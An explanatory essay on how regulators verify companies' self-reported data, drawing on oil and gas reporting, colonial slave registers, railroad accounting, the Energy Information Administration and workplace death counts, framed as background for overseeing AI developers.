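# How regulators check self-reported data with independent data collection, and whether this can work for AI developers

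## Why do regulators depend on the records of those they regulate?

Regulators, the public authorities that set and enforce rules for an industry, get much of their information about it from the companies in it. Drug makers run the trials of their own drugs, aircraft makers carry out their own test flights, and oil companies count their own spills. Self-reported data are figures that a regulated organisation compiles from its own records and sends to the regulator. Some regulators have also built an independent channel, a way to learn a fact without relying only on what the organisation chooses to report. Governments now face the same problem with the companies that train the most capable AI models, because those companies hold most of the records about the models.

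Regulators depend on companies' records because companies make them in the course of their work, whether or not a regulator wants them, and sending a copy costs very little. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists the ways a manufacturer learns about a hazard before any government does: it tests its products, hears complaints from customers and workers, and owns the production process. IBM, for instance, kept databases of the chemicals in its plants and of its employees' chemical exposure and medical histories.

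Reproducing a company's knowledge from outside is expensive and often fails. When David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine to their products, he had an agency laboratory test tobacco, paper and filters. The chemists repeated their tests hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and got nothing useful. Kessler found much better evidence inside the industry. The scale of monitoring is another obstacle. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes Occidental Petroleum, whose technicians had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities alone, producing between 4 and 7 million data points.

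Oil and gas operators in the United States, for example, report their own emissions, the amount of crude they spill, the results of pressure tests on their wells and the volume of gas they produce. Regulators review the forms and inspect some of the sites. Webb (2026), in *Regulators rely on fossil fuel industry data. How often is it wrong?*, asked 21 state agencies and five federal ones how they check these reports, and 12 state and three federal agencies answered. Texas, the largest producer, has 131 field inspectors. New Mexico, second in oil, has 18, while Michigan has 30, although New Mexico produced 238 times as much crude in September 2025. Louisiana's 71 inspectors visit the riskiest wells every year and the least risky about once in five years, so between visits the state relies mainly on what operators report.

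Most of the states that answered make operators attest that their figures are accurate, and most of the errors they find are typing mistakes or blank fields. Dwayne Purvis, an industry adviser whom Webb interviewed, thinks most operators report accurately. Texas has referred 81 cases of false data for enforcement since 2020, while Utah and Virginia say they have never found one. A state that seldom checks will seldom find false data, so a count of zero could mean that operators are honest or that the agency lacks the staff to search. Ted Borrego, an oil and gas attorney, described district engineers in Texas as looking to the east and saying, "Please God, don't let there be a problem."

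### Omission, convenient definitions and falsification

Self-reported data can mislead in three ways, and an authority needs different tools against each.

A regulator notices at once when a company sends no answer, but it has great difficulty telling an incomplete answer from a complete one. US law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances. Coglianese and colleagues recount that when the EPA offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had held studies back, the companies handed over 11,000 old ones. The drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell a medicine called Oraflex without disclosing deaths overseas among people who took it, and the drug had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States by the time the company withdrew it.

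A convenient definition produces figures that are correct under its own rule, but the rule covers less than a reader would suppose. For example, companies often report air pollution without measuring it. They multiply their equipment or activity by an approved emission factor, which is a published average. Scientific American reports that in 1996 the EPA's inspector general warned that the agency's reliance on industry studies could lead to factors that understate pollution, and that in 2001 congressional auditors found that actual emissions "can, and do, vary substantially" from the published factors.

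The National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that obtains and publishes government documents, released EPA records on the federal greenhouse gas reporting programme. By its account, oil and gas companies publicly urged the government to keep the programme, which they rely on for credibility, but privately pressed it to weaken a revised methane rule that would make them disclose much higher emissions. The motive is the Archive's interpretation of the records. Still, the episode shows that reported emissions can depend heavily on the counting rule, even when actual emissions are the same.

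Falsification is the deliberate entry of a wrong value. In the summer of 2024, Chevron and Civitas Resources told Colorado's oil and gas regulator that they suspected subcontractors of filing false data on pollution around old, plugged wells. Investigators found that two environmental consultancies had submitted altered laboratory reports between 2021 and 2024. *Falsification of Closure and Remediation Data* (Spencer Fane, 2025) gives the regulator's count as 3,275 false data points on 683 laboratory reports from 404 locations. The alterations hid arsenic and barium in soil and benzene in groundwater, and the state closed hundreds of sites as clean before anyone noticed (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Chevron says its contractor deceived both the company and the state. Regulators should worry most that the fraud came to light through the companies' own reports, because nobody can say whether the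 state would have found it alone.

A signed statement of accuracy gives some protection against falsification, because it exposes the signer to prosecution. It protects much less against omission, which is hard to prove, and not at all against the use of a favorable definition that the rules allow.

### Why an industry keeps quiet together

A regulator can try to order companies to hand over what they know. In the United States, an agency needs authority from Congress to do this, and it must already know enough to ask the right question. Companies will rarely volunteer more than a formal demand requires. For these reasons, Coglianese and colleagues treat information gathering as a strategic game in which the regulator's best hope comes from differences among the companies' interests.

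Their account starts from the companies' common interest in silence. If one manufacturer tells the regulator that a chemical is dangerous, or that a cleaner process works, the information applies to every manufacturer. Nobody can take it back, and the regulator can use it to design and defend stricter rules for all of them. A company usually loses nothing by keeping quiet, so each one gains from silence as long as all the others stay silent too.

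Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two companies, A and B, and invented payoffs (A's comes first in each pair).

| What the companies do | Payoffs if their interests are alike | Payoffs if B can gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A stays silent, B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| A reveals, B stays silent | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

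Suppose companies A and B have similar interests. If A expects B to stay silent, A stays silent too, because it earns 10 by staying silent and 8 by speaking. If A expects B to speak, A speaks, because it earns 6 by speaking and 0 by staying silent. B reasons in the same way. Both can see that each earns the most if both stay silent, and the paper predicts that they will. But either company would speak if it came to doubt that the other would stay silent.

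Now suppose that new rules would hurt B less than A. B earns 11 instead of 10 by speaking if A is silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A speaks, so B will speak whatever A does. A can foresee this and speaks too, to get 4 instead of 0. A company that would like to stay silent may also speak if it fears that its rival has B's payoffs. The regulator can also change the payoffs by rewarding companies that speak. If B earned only 9 by speaking while A was silent, a reward worth another 2 would make speaking its best choice whatever A did.

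Something similar happened in the 1970s, when makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used the gases in only a small part of its product range. The company announced that it would stop using them entirely, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. Industries retaliate against such defections. A former vice president of a large retail company said that after the firm cooperated with regulators, leaders of its trade association attacked it, and competitors sometimes tried to hold up its construction projects.

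The paper acknowledges that its game is simplified, since a company in it either tells the whole truth or says nothing. The game therefore explains omission better than it explains slanted or forged figures. A regulator that waits for one company to disclose what others withhold will also learn mostly what that company profits from disclosing.

### When a company gains by telling the truth

Economists have studied the narrower question of one company facing one authority. Write *p* for the chance that the authority detects a false report, *F* for the penalty that follows, and *g* for what the company gains by misreporting. A company that cares only about money reports truthfully when

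*p* × *F* > *g*.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, brought self-reporting into the economic theory of law enforcement. They found that it saves the authority the cost of catching those who confess, and that it gives those who confess a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, use a version in which the authority audits only companies that report no harm. A company that has caused harm then confesses if the fine for admitting it is no greater than the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine for hiding it. Here *g* is the fine for admitting harm, the smaller of the two, which the company avoids by keeping quiet.

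Suppose an operator can save $100,000 by reporting that a polluted site is clean, and the penalty for a false report is $1 million. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the operator is better off reporting honestly. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected penalty is only $50,000, so a false report is profitable unless the authority raises the penalty above $2 million. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected penalty is $100 and the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a false report, and if there is no chance of detection, no fine is large enough.

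Well before that point, the fine reaches a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Rablen and Samuel accordingly assume a maximum fine smaller than the profit a monopolist would make. Actual penalties tend to be modest. Aghorn, a Texas oil company, was prosecuted after a worker and his wife died from hydrogen sulfide at one of its sites in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Aghorn*, a service company called Kodiak had made false statements about the soundness of Aghorn's injection wells in forms and pressure charts filed with the state. Aghorn was fined $1 million and Kodiak $400,000, and an Aghorn executive received five months in prison. In Texas the minimum penalty for filing a false document is $1,000, and the state regulator told Webb that district attorneys do not commonly take up such cases. When an authority detects a false report and does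 nothing, the company's expected fine is no higher than if the report had gone undetected.

*F* also includes non-monetary penalties, such as closer scrutiny and slow decisions for a company that will need the regulator's approval again next year. Like fines, these penalties apply only if the company is caught.

The chance of detection is also lower than the rate of inspection. Suppose the authority checks one site in five, but its inspectors read the same altered laboratory report that the operator filed and detect the alteration one time in ten. Then *p* is 2 percent, the expected penalty in the example is $20,000, and filing the false report is profitable. How well random checks detect false reports depends on what the checker measures, and hiring more people to read the same documents helps only a little.

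In practice, a company has to search for its own violations, which Kaplow and Shavell assume it already knows. The search leaves evidence that a regulator or a court might later use against the company. To make companies less reluctant to search, the EPA introduced a policy in 1995 that waives or cuts the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through normal enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of the others. Three large cases account for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 disclosed violations, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. But the proposed fines, before any reduction, were also lower for the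 disclosed violations. Companies seem to have disclosed paperwork violations far more readily than emissions violations.

### Independence of the collector and of the source

An independent channel is useful largely because it raises *p*, and how much it raises *p* depends on who handles the data at each stage. Collector independence means that the industry does not control the body that gathers and publishes the data, even if the industry supplies the numbers. The US Energy Information Administration, a government statistical agency, has this independence when it collects figures from energy companies. Source independence means that someone other than the regulated organisation makes the underlying record or measurement.

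Data from an outside contractor can still lack source independence. Colorado's false reports came from consultants who worked for the operators. In Texas, executives of a wastewater testing laboratory admitted to falsifying results, or helping to, over about three years, so that treatment plants appeared to meet their limits for ammonia, phosphorus and *E. coli* (Wastewater Digest, *Texas laboratory executives plead guilty in wastewater data falsification case*). When the regulated organisation chooses and pays whoever takes the measurement, it is safer to treat the result as the organisation's own.

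Financial auditors follow rules on how far to trust a company's own evidence. Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, auditors generally treat evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence they obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must also consider whether the company has altered electronic information it received from outsiders before giving it to the auditors.

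Applied to regulators, these principles give a rough ranking of five channels, from the least independent to the most.

| Channel | Who makes the underlying record | Example for an oil well |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the company's records directly | The company | The operator fills in a statistical agency's form on monthly output |
| Auditing the records | The company, with an outsider testing them | An examiner compares the form with meter logs and original laboratory files |
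| Using other people's records | A third party, for its own purposes | A pipeline company's receipts show how much gas it took from the well |
| Asking other people | Workers, customers or neighbours, in answer to the authority | A survey asks well crews about spills |
| Measuring the thing itself | The authority | An inspector takes a soil sample and sends it to the state's laboratory |

All five channels can have collector independence, but only the last three can have source independence. Auditing ranks above plain collection because an auditor can check the original documents behind a summary figure and repeat the calculation. The order of the third and fourth channels is more debatable. Other people's records are often better than their memories, but some of those records pass through the regulated company or repeat a number it supplied. In a survey, the authority chooses the questions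 and hears the answers directly, although workers may still fear their employer.

The ranking concerns only independence, and a more independent channel can answer a given question less well. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* warns auditors that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable. An operator's production ledger covers every day of the year, while an inspector's gauge covers one afternoon, when the crew may have taken special care because the inspector was there.

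No single channel deals with all three faults. A statistical agency that writes its own form can fix the definitions, but the operator can still enter a false number. A soil sample can expose a forged laboratory report for that site, but it cannot reveal a spill at a site the operator never mentioned. The authority needs someone else's list or a witness to find that spill. The Aghorn sentence requires a third party to witness or conduct at least 33 of the company's well tests during its year of probation. Watching the company's crew run a test is close to an audit, whereas a third party that runs the test alone with its own gauge is measuring the well independently.

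## What changes when a government agency collects an industry's records itself?

When an agency takes over the collection of an industry's records, the collector becomes independent of the companies, but the companies still make the records. Governments have tried this arrangement for more than two centuries. Their gains depended mainly on whether they could set the definitions and compare returns.

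### Registers of enslaved people in the British colonies

Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery legal in its colonies until 1834. Planters could legally keep the people they already held but could not buy anyone newly shipped from Africa. Officials had no list of who was on a plantation before the ban that they could use to identify people smuggled in later.

*Monitoring the Abolition of the International Slave Trade* (Engerman 2012) credits James Stephen of the Colonial Office with the remedy of making owners register everyone they held. A Privy Council order of 26 March 1812 created a public registry in Trinidad to prevent the "illegal and clandestine importation of Slaves". The order treated anyone left unregistered as free, which gave owners a strong reason to comply. Owners filed new returns about every three years. According to the National Archives of Trinidad and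 Tobago's *Registry of Slaves*, the books list each person's name, age, colour, sex, occupation and country of origin, along with births, deaths and changes of ownership.

Trinidad had no elected assembly, so London could impose the registry by decree. In most of the older colonies, slave owners controlled the assemblies, and the government preferred to let those assemblies pass their own laws. In 1815 the African Institution, an abolitionist society, published a report urging Parliament to act. Barbados then passed a registry act, which appears in the Colonial Department's *Additional Colonial Laws regarding slaves* (1817). The act opens by attributing the worry about smuggling to opinion in "the mother country". According to the African Institution, the Bahamas assembly refused to pass a register act and accepted only a numerical census.

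The British Parliament's *Papers relating to the treatment of slaves in the colonies* (1818) record that Parliament asked that year for accounts of the increase and decrease of each colony's enslaved population. An act of July 1819, *59° Georgii III, cap. CXX*, created a registrar in London to receive copies of the colonial returns. Once a copy was in London, a colonial clerk could not alter the original return without making it differ from the copy.

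The check on smuggling was a stock-and-flow balance. If nobody has arrived unlawfully, the counts from two successive registers should satisfy

closing count = opening count + births + lawful arrivals − deaths − lawful departures.

Suppose a plantation has 200 people at one registration. Over the next three years, 15 are born, 6 arrive from other owners in the colony, 24 die, and 3 are sold or freed. The owner also buys 9 smuggled adults.

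| | Owner reports all deaths | Owner hides nine deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Opening count | 200 | 200 |
| Births | 15 | 15 |
| Lawful arrivals | 6 | 6 |
| Deaths | 24 | 15 |
| Lawful departures | 3 | 3 |
| Expected closing count | 194 | 203 |
| People on the new list | 203 | 203 |
| Unexplained people | 9 | 0 |

The nine extra people show up in the totals if the owner reports every death, but the totals still balance if he leaves out nine deaths and gives the smuggled adults the names of the dead. The arithmetic catches an owner who lies about the number of people but tells the truth about births and deaths, and the owner supplies all of these figures.

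A register of names makes the fraud harder than a headcount does. *From Slaves to Enslaved People*, a history of the registers as early identity documents, lists stature, distinguishing marks and kin among the details colonies recorded. A smuggled man of 20 could not easily pass for a dead man of 50, or at all for a newborn. Some registers also made new arrivals easy to find. The catalogue of the National Archives in London describes a Trinidad volume with a separate index of people "born or imported since the 1815 register". Sales within a colony offered another check. A purchase in one owner's return should match a sale in another's, so an owner who invented a purchase would need a second owner to report a false sale.

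It is much less clear how many smuggled people the registers detected. The first Trinidad registration counted roughly 25,700 people, several thousand more than earlier returns had shown, and abolitionists took the increase as evidence of smuggling. But owners had a reason to understate the earlier counts because they were taxed on them, so the increase could also have come from more accurate counting.

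Historians who studied the later Caribbean registers, notably Barry Higman, found little sign of large-scale illegal imports of enslaved people from Africa. Registration may have deterred smuggling, or there may have been little smuggling to deter. In Mauritius, a British colony in the Indian Ocean, smuggling continued on a large scale for years after registration began, and a British commission of inquiry found the island's registers badly unreliable. Registration therefore worked much less well where owners had a ready supply of smuggled people and local officials did little to intervene.

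The Caribbean returns were most useful for showing something few owners had tried to obscure, that deaths exceeded births in most of the sugar colonies. In the early 1830s, abolitionists in Parliament used the shrinking totals as evidence against slavery. The registers had another use after abolition, when the office that kept them worked alongside the commission that paid owners for the people they had held. The National Archives holds these records as *Office of Registry of Colonial Slaves and Slave Compensation Commission*.

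### Railroad accounts

The United States had a different problem with its railroads. Each company kept its books in its own way, though nobody doubted roughly how much track it had. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate railroads and let it require an annual report from each one on its capital, debts, earnings, expenses and employees.

A standard form is of little use if companies fill it in from books that follow different accounting rules. Suppose a railroad takes in $10 million in a year, spends $7 million running its trains and spends $1 million replacing wooden bridges with steel ones. Its profit is $2 million if it treats the bridges as repairs and $3 million if it treats them as an investment. Both entries can be honest, but a commission judging whether freight rates are too high will reach different answers depending on which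 one the railroad uses.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 extended the Interstate Commerce Commission's control from the reports that railroads filed to the accounts they kept. The commission could now prescribe those accounts, and the act forbade railroads to keep any others. Its examiners could inspect the books at any time, and making a false entry became a crime. The railroads contested both the accounting rules and the inspections. In 1913, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by the Kansas City Southern Railway to a rule that made railroads charge abandoned track to operating expenses. In 1915, the court held that the commission's right to inspect accounts and memoranda did not cover correspondence, but Congress added correspondence in 1920.

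Prescribed accounts make it harder for a company to choose definitions that suit it, because it has to apply the regulator's rule when it first records a payment. They also help examiners detect falsification, since a total can be traced back to its voucher. But the railroads' own clerks still made the entries, and the railroads knew that the commission would use the accounts when setting maximum rates, a power the 1906 act had also given it.

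### How the oil industry became the government's statistician

For most of the twentieth century, the US oil industry collected its own figures and the government used them. In *Organizing Information about the Modern Oil Industry*, Pratt traces this arrangement to the First World War. Standard Oil had been the only organisation with good national statistics, but the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. When the government needed to direct oil to the war in Europe, its new chief oil statistician, Frank Silsbee, found no competent figures in Washington. He turned to an industry committee, and by his estimate about 500 oil company employees were soon preparing reports for him.

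The committee's leaders founded the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, in 1919. Its first secretary-general, Robert Welch, wanted to gather statistics from every company, but many refused because they feared rivals would see their figures. Welch and the president of Standard Oil of Indiana nearly came to blows over the issue at a board meeting. Welch won the companies over by keeping their figures secret. He used a code so that his own staff could add up the returns without knowing which company had sent them, and API published only totals.

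For weekly production figures, Welch used the scouts that oil companies already employed to spy on their competitors' wells, which cost the industry about $1 million a year. The scouts were happy to report to API because they were giving away other companies' secrets. API compared estimates from different scouts in the same field and checked them against the official figures, which came out months later. This gave the industry's own association some source independence, because a company's rivals estimated its production. Refining was harder to observe from outside, and API's monthly refinery figures at first covered only about 55 percent of national capacity.

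Government agencies were short of money after the war and welcomed API's figures, which were free. Pratt points out that the agencies therefore had no incentive to build their own capacity to collect data. API said it would stop collecting any statistic that someone else could supply accurately and on time, but no agency could do so. Welch believed that good statistics would persuade officials that further regulation was futile, so the industry had a political interest in the figures from the start.

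By the 1970s the agencies had relied on the industry for half a century. API had published annual estimates of crude oil reserves since 1946, and the American Gas Association (AGA) had published estimates of gas reserves since 1945. Reserves are the part of a known deposit that a company can profitably extract, so estimates depend on prices and engineering judgment as well as geology. Committees of industry geologists and engineers made the estimates, and the associations kept the figures for individual fields confidential until 1975.

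### The embargo and the reserves questionnaire

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States. Oil prices more than doubled, drivers queued for gasoline, and oil company profits rose. Congress wanted to know how much oil the country had, and learned that the government relied mainly on data from the industry. The foreword to a 1974 study published by the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs stated that critical energy decisions had rested on "incomplete and inaccurate information".

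Rumours spread that full tankers were waiting offshore for prices to rise. Kemp, a market analyst at Reuters, cites a February 1974 poll in which 53 percent agreed that the real trouble was that the government did not seem to know how serious the shortage would be. In 1979, 65 percent still blamed high prices on companies holding back production, more than the 59 percent who blamed the exporting countries. Between 1973 and 1975, at least 25 of the 39 permanent committees of Congress held hearings on the crisis.

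Many people suspected the companies of hiding oil, which is different from falsifying statistics. Adam Sieminski, a former head of the federal energy statistics agency, told the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange in 2025 that nobody really felt the industry's data was being manipulated, and that people only objected to depending on it. He may be understating the distrust at the time. Tippee (2011), an editor at an oil industry journal, recalls that John O'Leary, soon to be deputy secretary of energy, told Congress in early 1977 that reserves data gathered under the industry's sponsorship were not credible.

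A 1974 law had already created the Federal Energy Administration (FEA) and required it to produce a "complete and independent analysis" of the country's oil and gas reserves. *Domestic Energy Resource and Reserve Estimates* (Keller, 1977), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes how the FEA sent more than 22,000 questionnaires to the operators of oil and gas fields, asking each for its own estimate of reserves. About 10,000 produced nothing usable, often because the company had gone out of business or did not reply. The nearly 12,000 usable answers still covered 97 percent of the country's oil production and 95 percent of its gas production.

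The FEA then checked the answers against engineering studies of 59 large fields, which held half the country's proved oil reserves and about 30 percent of its gas reserves. Government engineers and private contractors did the studies, and the FEA let the contractors choose the method for each field. In most cases they used existing interpretations of the geology and some additional facts from the operators, so the studies were closer to an audit than to a new measurement.

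The FEA's totals were 11 percent higher than API's for oil and 3 percent higher than AGA's for gas. *Legislative Mandates for Energy Model Documentation and Access* (Mason, 1979) reports the GAO's finding that most totals from four agencies' studies differed from the industry's by no more than about 10 percent.

This is fairly good evidence against a large fraud in the industry's totals. It is weaker than four independent studies would be, because the FEA surveyed the same companies whose engineers sat on the API and AGA committees. A company that had misled API could have repeated its figure to the FEA. Most of the support comes from the field studies, which covered only the largest fields.

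Both official totals were also higher than the industry's, as a critic would have predicted if companies were understating their oil to justify higher prices. The gap for oil was roughly 4 billion barrels, or about eight months of US consumption at the 1975 rate, but differences in definition could easily explain it. The FEA's published total of 42.1 billion barrels included 4.1 billion that companies could recover only after installing more equipment in some fields.

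Definitions and methods mattered even more for undiscovered oil. In 1972 the US Geological Survey, a government agency with no stake in the industry, estimated undiscovered oil and gas liquids at 450 billion barrels. It lowered this to 200 to 400 billion in 1974 and to 61 to 149 billion in 1975. The 1972 figure included deposits under as much as 8,200 feet of water, while the 1974 figure included only those under 660 feet or less. The agency's estimates differed from one another far more than the FEA's figures differed from API's, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because undiscovered oil is much harder to estimate than reserves.

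None of this restored public trust. Mason blames the lack of a common format, which left readers unable to compare the agencies' reports. The FEA's questionnaire also attracted suspicion because of how it was designed. Martin Lobel, a lawyer who spoke for a group called the Citizens' Energy Platform, told Congress that the FEA admitted conferring privately with API before sending out the form, and that it had deleted 11 questions at API's suggestion. He said the deletions removed almost all the relevant data. Lobel was a committed critic, and he did not specify in his testimony what the 11 questions asked. An agency might reasonably consult companies about which questions their records can answer. But if his account is right, the industry helped choose the questions for the independent study, and the public had no say.

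### The Energy Information Administration

Congress responded by letting the FEA compel companies to report, through the 1974 act and another law a month later. In 1976 Senator Floyd Haskell proposed an amendment to create a separate statistical office inside the FEA, and the Senate accepted it by 46 votes to 45. The following year Congress created the Department of Energy and turned the office into the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

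According to *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020), the EIA can demand answers under oath, issue subpoenas and enter business premises to inspect fuel stocks and records. Its head can collect data and publish statistical reports without anyone's approval. Major energy consumers, as well as producers, must answer the agency's questions, which gives it a basis for its proposed survey of data centres.

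The companies resisted less than one might expect. An Exxon vice president told Congress in 1974 that energy figures needed the same credibility as official statistics on employment or prices, and a Gulf Oil executive accepted that companies should have to report their operations and inventories. Tippee reports that the American Petroleum Institute and the American Gas Association asked in 1976 to hand their reserves work to the government. A company that reports accurately gains little if nobody believes its figures, and having a government agency collect them could make them believable.

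In May 1981 the EIA published reserves estimates for 1979. Its estimates for 1980, the first it made alone, came out that October. The transfer slowed publication somewhat at first, because the agency was introducing new estimation methods and reporting requirements at the same time.

Tippee objects that companies still supply the underlying figures, and that this could change only if the government drilled its own wells. He is right that taking over the forms did not give the EIA an independent source of data.

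Still, operators can no longer choose whether to report. An operator could decline to take part in API's collection, or join and later withdraw, but it has a legal duty to answer the EIA. Sieminski notes that the agency can take a company to court for withholding data. This matters most for omission, because a total based on voluntary reports may leave out the companies with the most to hide, and nobody can tell how much is missing.

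The government could also see the individual returns. Welch's code had kept even his own staff from knowing whose figures they were adding, which helped win the companies' trust but made false returns hard to catch. A statistician who has one company's figures for several years can ask why its reserves rose while its drilling stopped, or why its estimate differs from that of a partner in the same field. The 10 percent agreement of the 1970s is little evidence that any particular company reported accurately, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national total.

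Reserves also have a stock-and-flow balance. The closing figure equals the opening figure plus discoveries and revisions, minus production. Suppose a field starts the year with 100 million barrels, produces 8 million and finds no more. Without revisions, it should end with 92 million. If the operator reports 98 million, it must enter an upward revision of 6 million, and the agency can ask for the reason. But a revision is a judgment, unlike a birth or a death, and a higher oil price or a better recovery method can justify one. The agency can therefore use the balance to decide where to ask questions, but can seldom use it to prove that a figure is false.

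Common definitions were probably the largest technical gain. The GAO counted 261 energy-related programmes across 44 federal agencies and bureaus in 1976, and some of the agencies used the same terms to mean different things. When companies fill in the same form using the same definitions, a reader can add up their answers and compare one year with the next. The agency still has to know what it wants to learn. In 1978 the GAO found that the EIA had not adequately defined what data it needed or planned how it would use them. The GAO considered this criticism directly relevant to the detailed financial reports that Congress had told the EIA to collect from major energy companies.

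As far as anyone can tell, credibility improved more than accuracy did. The early government studies had found no large error for the EIA to correct. Yet Kemp now calls the agency's data by far the best of its kind in the world, and traders, companies and legislators with opposed interests use the same figures. People who distrust the oil industry accept numbers from the EIA that they might well have rejected from API. Some of that trust is reasonable, because the agency has powers of inspection and no stake in oil prices, but some people may overlook that the same operators still supply the data.

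The EIA also depends on the government for money and staff. It produced no reserves report in 2011 after a fight over the federal budget. Sieminski said that the agency began 2025 with about 350 full-time employees and would be limited to 246 from that October, and that its natural gas division had lost more people than other divisions. Mandatory reporting makes a false return more likely to be detected only if the agency has enough people to read the returns.

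### Statistics against enforcement

The EIA's founders deliberately kept it separate from regulatory work. GAO's *Improvement of Federal Capabilities To Collect and Analyze Energy Data* (March 1976) advised Congress to put data collection where energy policy would not influence it. Mason quotes GAO as saying the same year that the data agency should have no "regulatory or policy functions". A second GAO report, *Improvements Still Needed in Federal Energy Data Collection, Analysis, and Reporting* (June 1976), recommended an independent data unit inside a new energy department.

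The auditors worried mainly about pressure from the government. The FEA regulated oil prices, promoted the administration's energy plans and published the figures that supported both. Critics suspected it of adjusting the figures to suit those policies. Joseph Fisher, of the research group Resources for the Future, told Congress that agencies that run rationing or price controls are bad at appraising things objectively.

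Separating data collection from enforcement also affects what companies are willing to report. If the office that counts oil spills also fines companies for them, a company that honestly reports a spill risks a fine. A promise never to use a company's report against it removes much of the gain from lying, which is *g* in the condition for truthful reporting, *p* × *F* > *g*. The agency can then get honest answers even when *p*, its chance of detecting a lie, is small.

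That promise is now part of US law for many official statistics. Lawson and colleagues report that the EIA holds its confidential information under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002. When an agency collects data under a pledge to use them only for statistics, the act bars it from using an identifiable return for regulation, law enforcement or any other decision that affects the respondent, unless the respondent consents. An official who wilfully discloses such a return can go to prison for up to five years.

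Under this promise, a statistician who finds strong signs of a violation in a protected return cannot pass the return to an inspector. The regulator may know from published totals that an industry has a problem without learning which company causes it. That hardly matters for a question such as how fast oil reserves are falling, but it makes the protected return almost useless to a regulator trying to find out, for example, whether one operator has concealed a leak.

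Companies have had reason to doubt such promises. In the 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, investigated acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company and demanded the company's own copies of forms it had sent to the Census Bureau. The law forbade the bureau to release the forms, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that this did not protect the company's copies, so the FTC could have them. Until Congress extended the protection to companies' copies in 1962, a company's candid answers to the census could be used as evidence against it.

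The FTC later tried to run a large statistical programme itself, the Line of Business programme, which began in the mid-1970s. Big manufacturers published one profit figure for the whole company, which hid how much they earned in each market. The FTC ordered about 450 of the largest to break down their sales, costs, profits and assets among some 260 industry categories. Economists wanted the data to study whether concentrated markets produced higher profits, but the companies saw an antitrust enforcer asking where they made their money.

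Many of the companies sued. They argued that the orders would cost too much, that the FTC had not followed the proper procedures, and that it could not be trusted with such sensitive figures. They also objected that the categories did not match the way they kept their books. A company that makes refrigerators and washing machines in one factory has to decide how much of the factory's rent to charge to each, and a different rule will move profit from one line to the other. The ICC had faced the same problem with railroads, but it could prescribe how they kept their ledgers. The FTC could prescribe only the reporting form, so some of the figures it received depended on allocations that companies made for the survey.

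In 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FTC's orders, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But the FTC collected the data only for the years up to 1977 and later abandoned the programme. In 1980 Congress limited the returns to statistical use and allowed only designated, sworn employees to examine an individual company's report. FTC investigators who wanted the same figures for a case had to demand them from the company again under their ordinary powers.

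## How can a regulator count events from records the regulated party does not hold?

The energy statisticians and railroad examiners worked from companies' own figures, but some events also leave records elsewhere. When a roofer dies in a fall, a doctor or coroner certifies the death, the police may write a report, an insurer may pay a claim and a local newspaper may run a story. An agency that gathers enough of these records can count such deaths even if the employer does not report them. The United States has counted deaths at work this way nationally since 1992, through the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries.

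### Why a survey of employers could not count deaths

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) added deaths to its injury survey in 1939, but participation was voluntary for employers. A 1970 law required most private employers to keep injury records, and BLS then designed a new annual survey covering 1972 onwards. According to the agency's own history of the programme, *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, this survey also "failed to produce a reliable count of workplace fatalities".

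One reason is that deaths at work are too rare for a sample to count well. Suppose an industry has 60 deaths in a year and the survey covers one employer in 30. On average the survey will find two deaths, which multiplied by 30 gives the correct total of 60. But in some years it will find none and in others four, so the estimate can jump from 0 to 120 even if the work is no more dangerous. Injuries are far more common, so the same sample can measure them reasonably well.

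The survey also left out many of the people who die at work, because it does not cover the self-employed, farms with ten or fewer employees, private households or federal workers. Self-employed people made up 888 of the 5,070 deaths that BLS counted in 2024, more than one in six. They have no employer to report for them, so the survey would have missed these deaths even if every employer had reported honestly.

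Other organisations, including the non-profit National Safety Council and the federal institute for workplace safety research, made their own estimates. By the late 1980s the figures ranged from 3,000 to 11,000 deaths a year, so people who disagreed about whether American workplaces were dangerous could each cite a number that supported their view.

In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences study funded by Congress recommended that the government stop relying on employers to count workplace deaths. It advised compiling complete counts from administrative records, such as death certificates and workers' compensation (work injury insurance) reports, which are made for other purposes. In 1989 the Keystone group, a national policy dialogue on injury records, urged the development of an accepted method of counting. Its report said that an accepted count "should mute controversy", since much of the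 controversy came from competing estimates.

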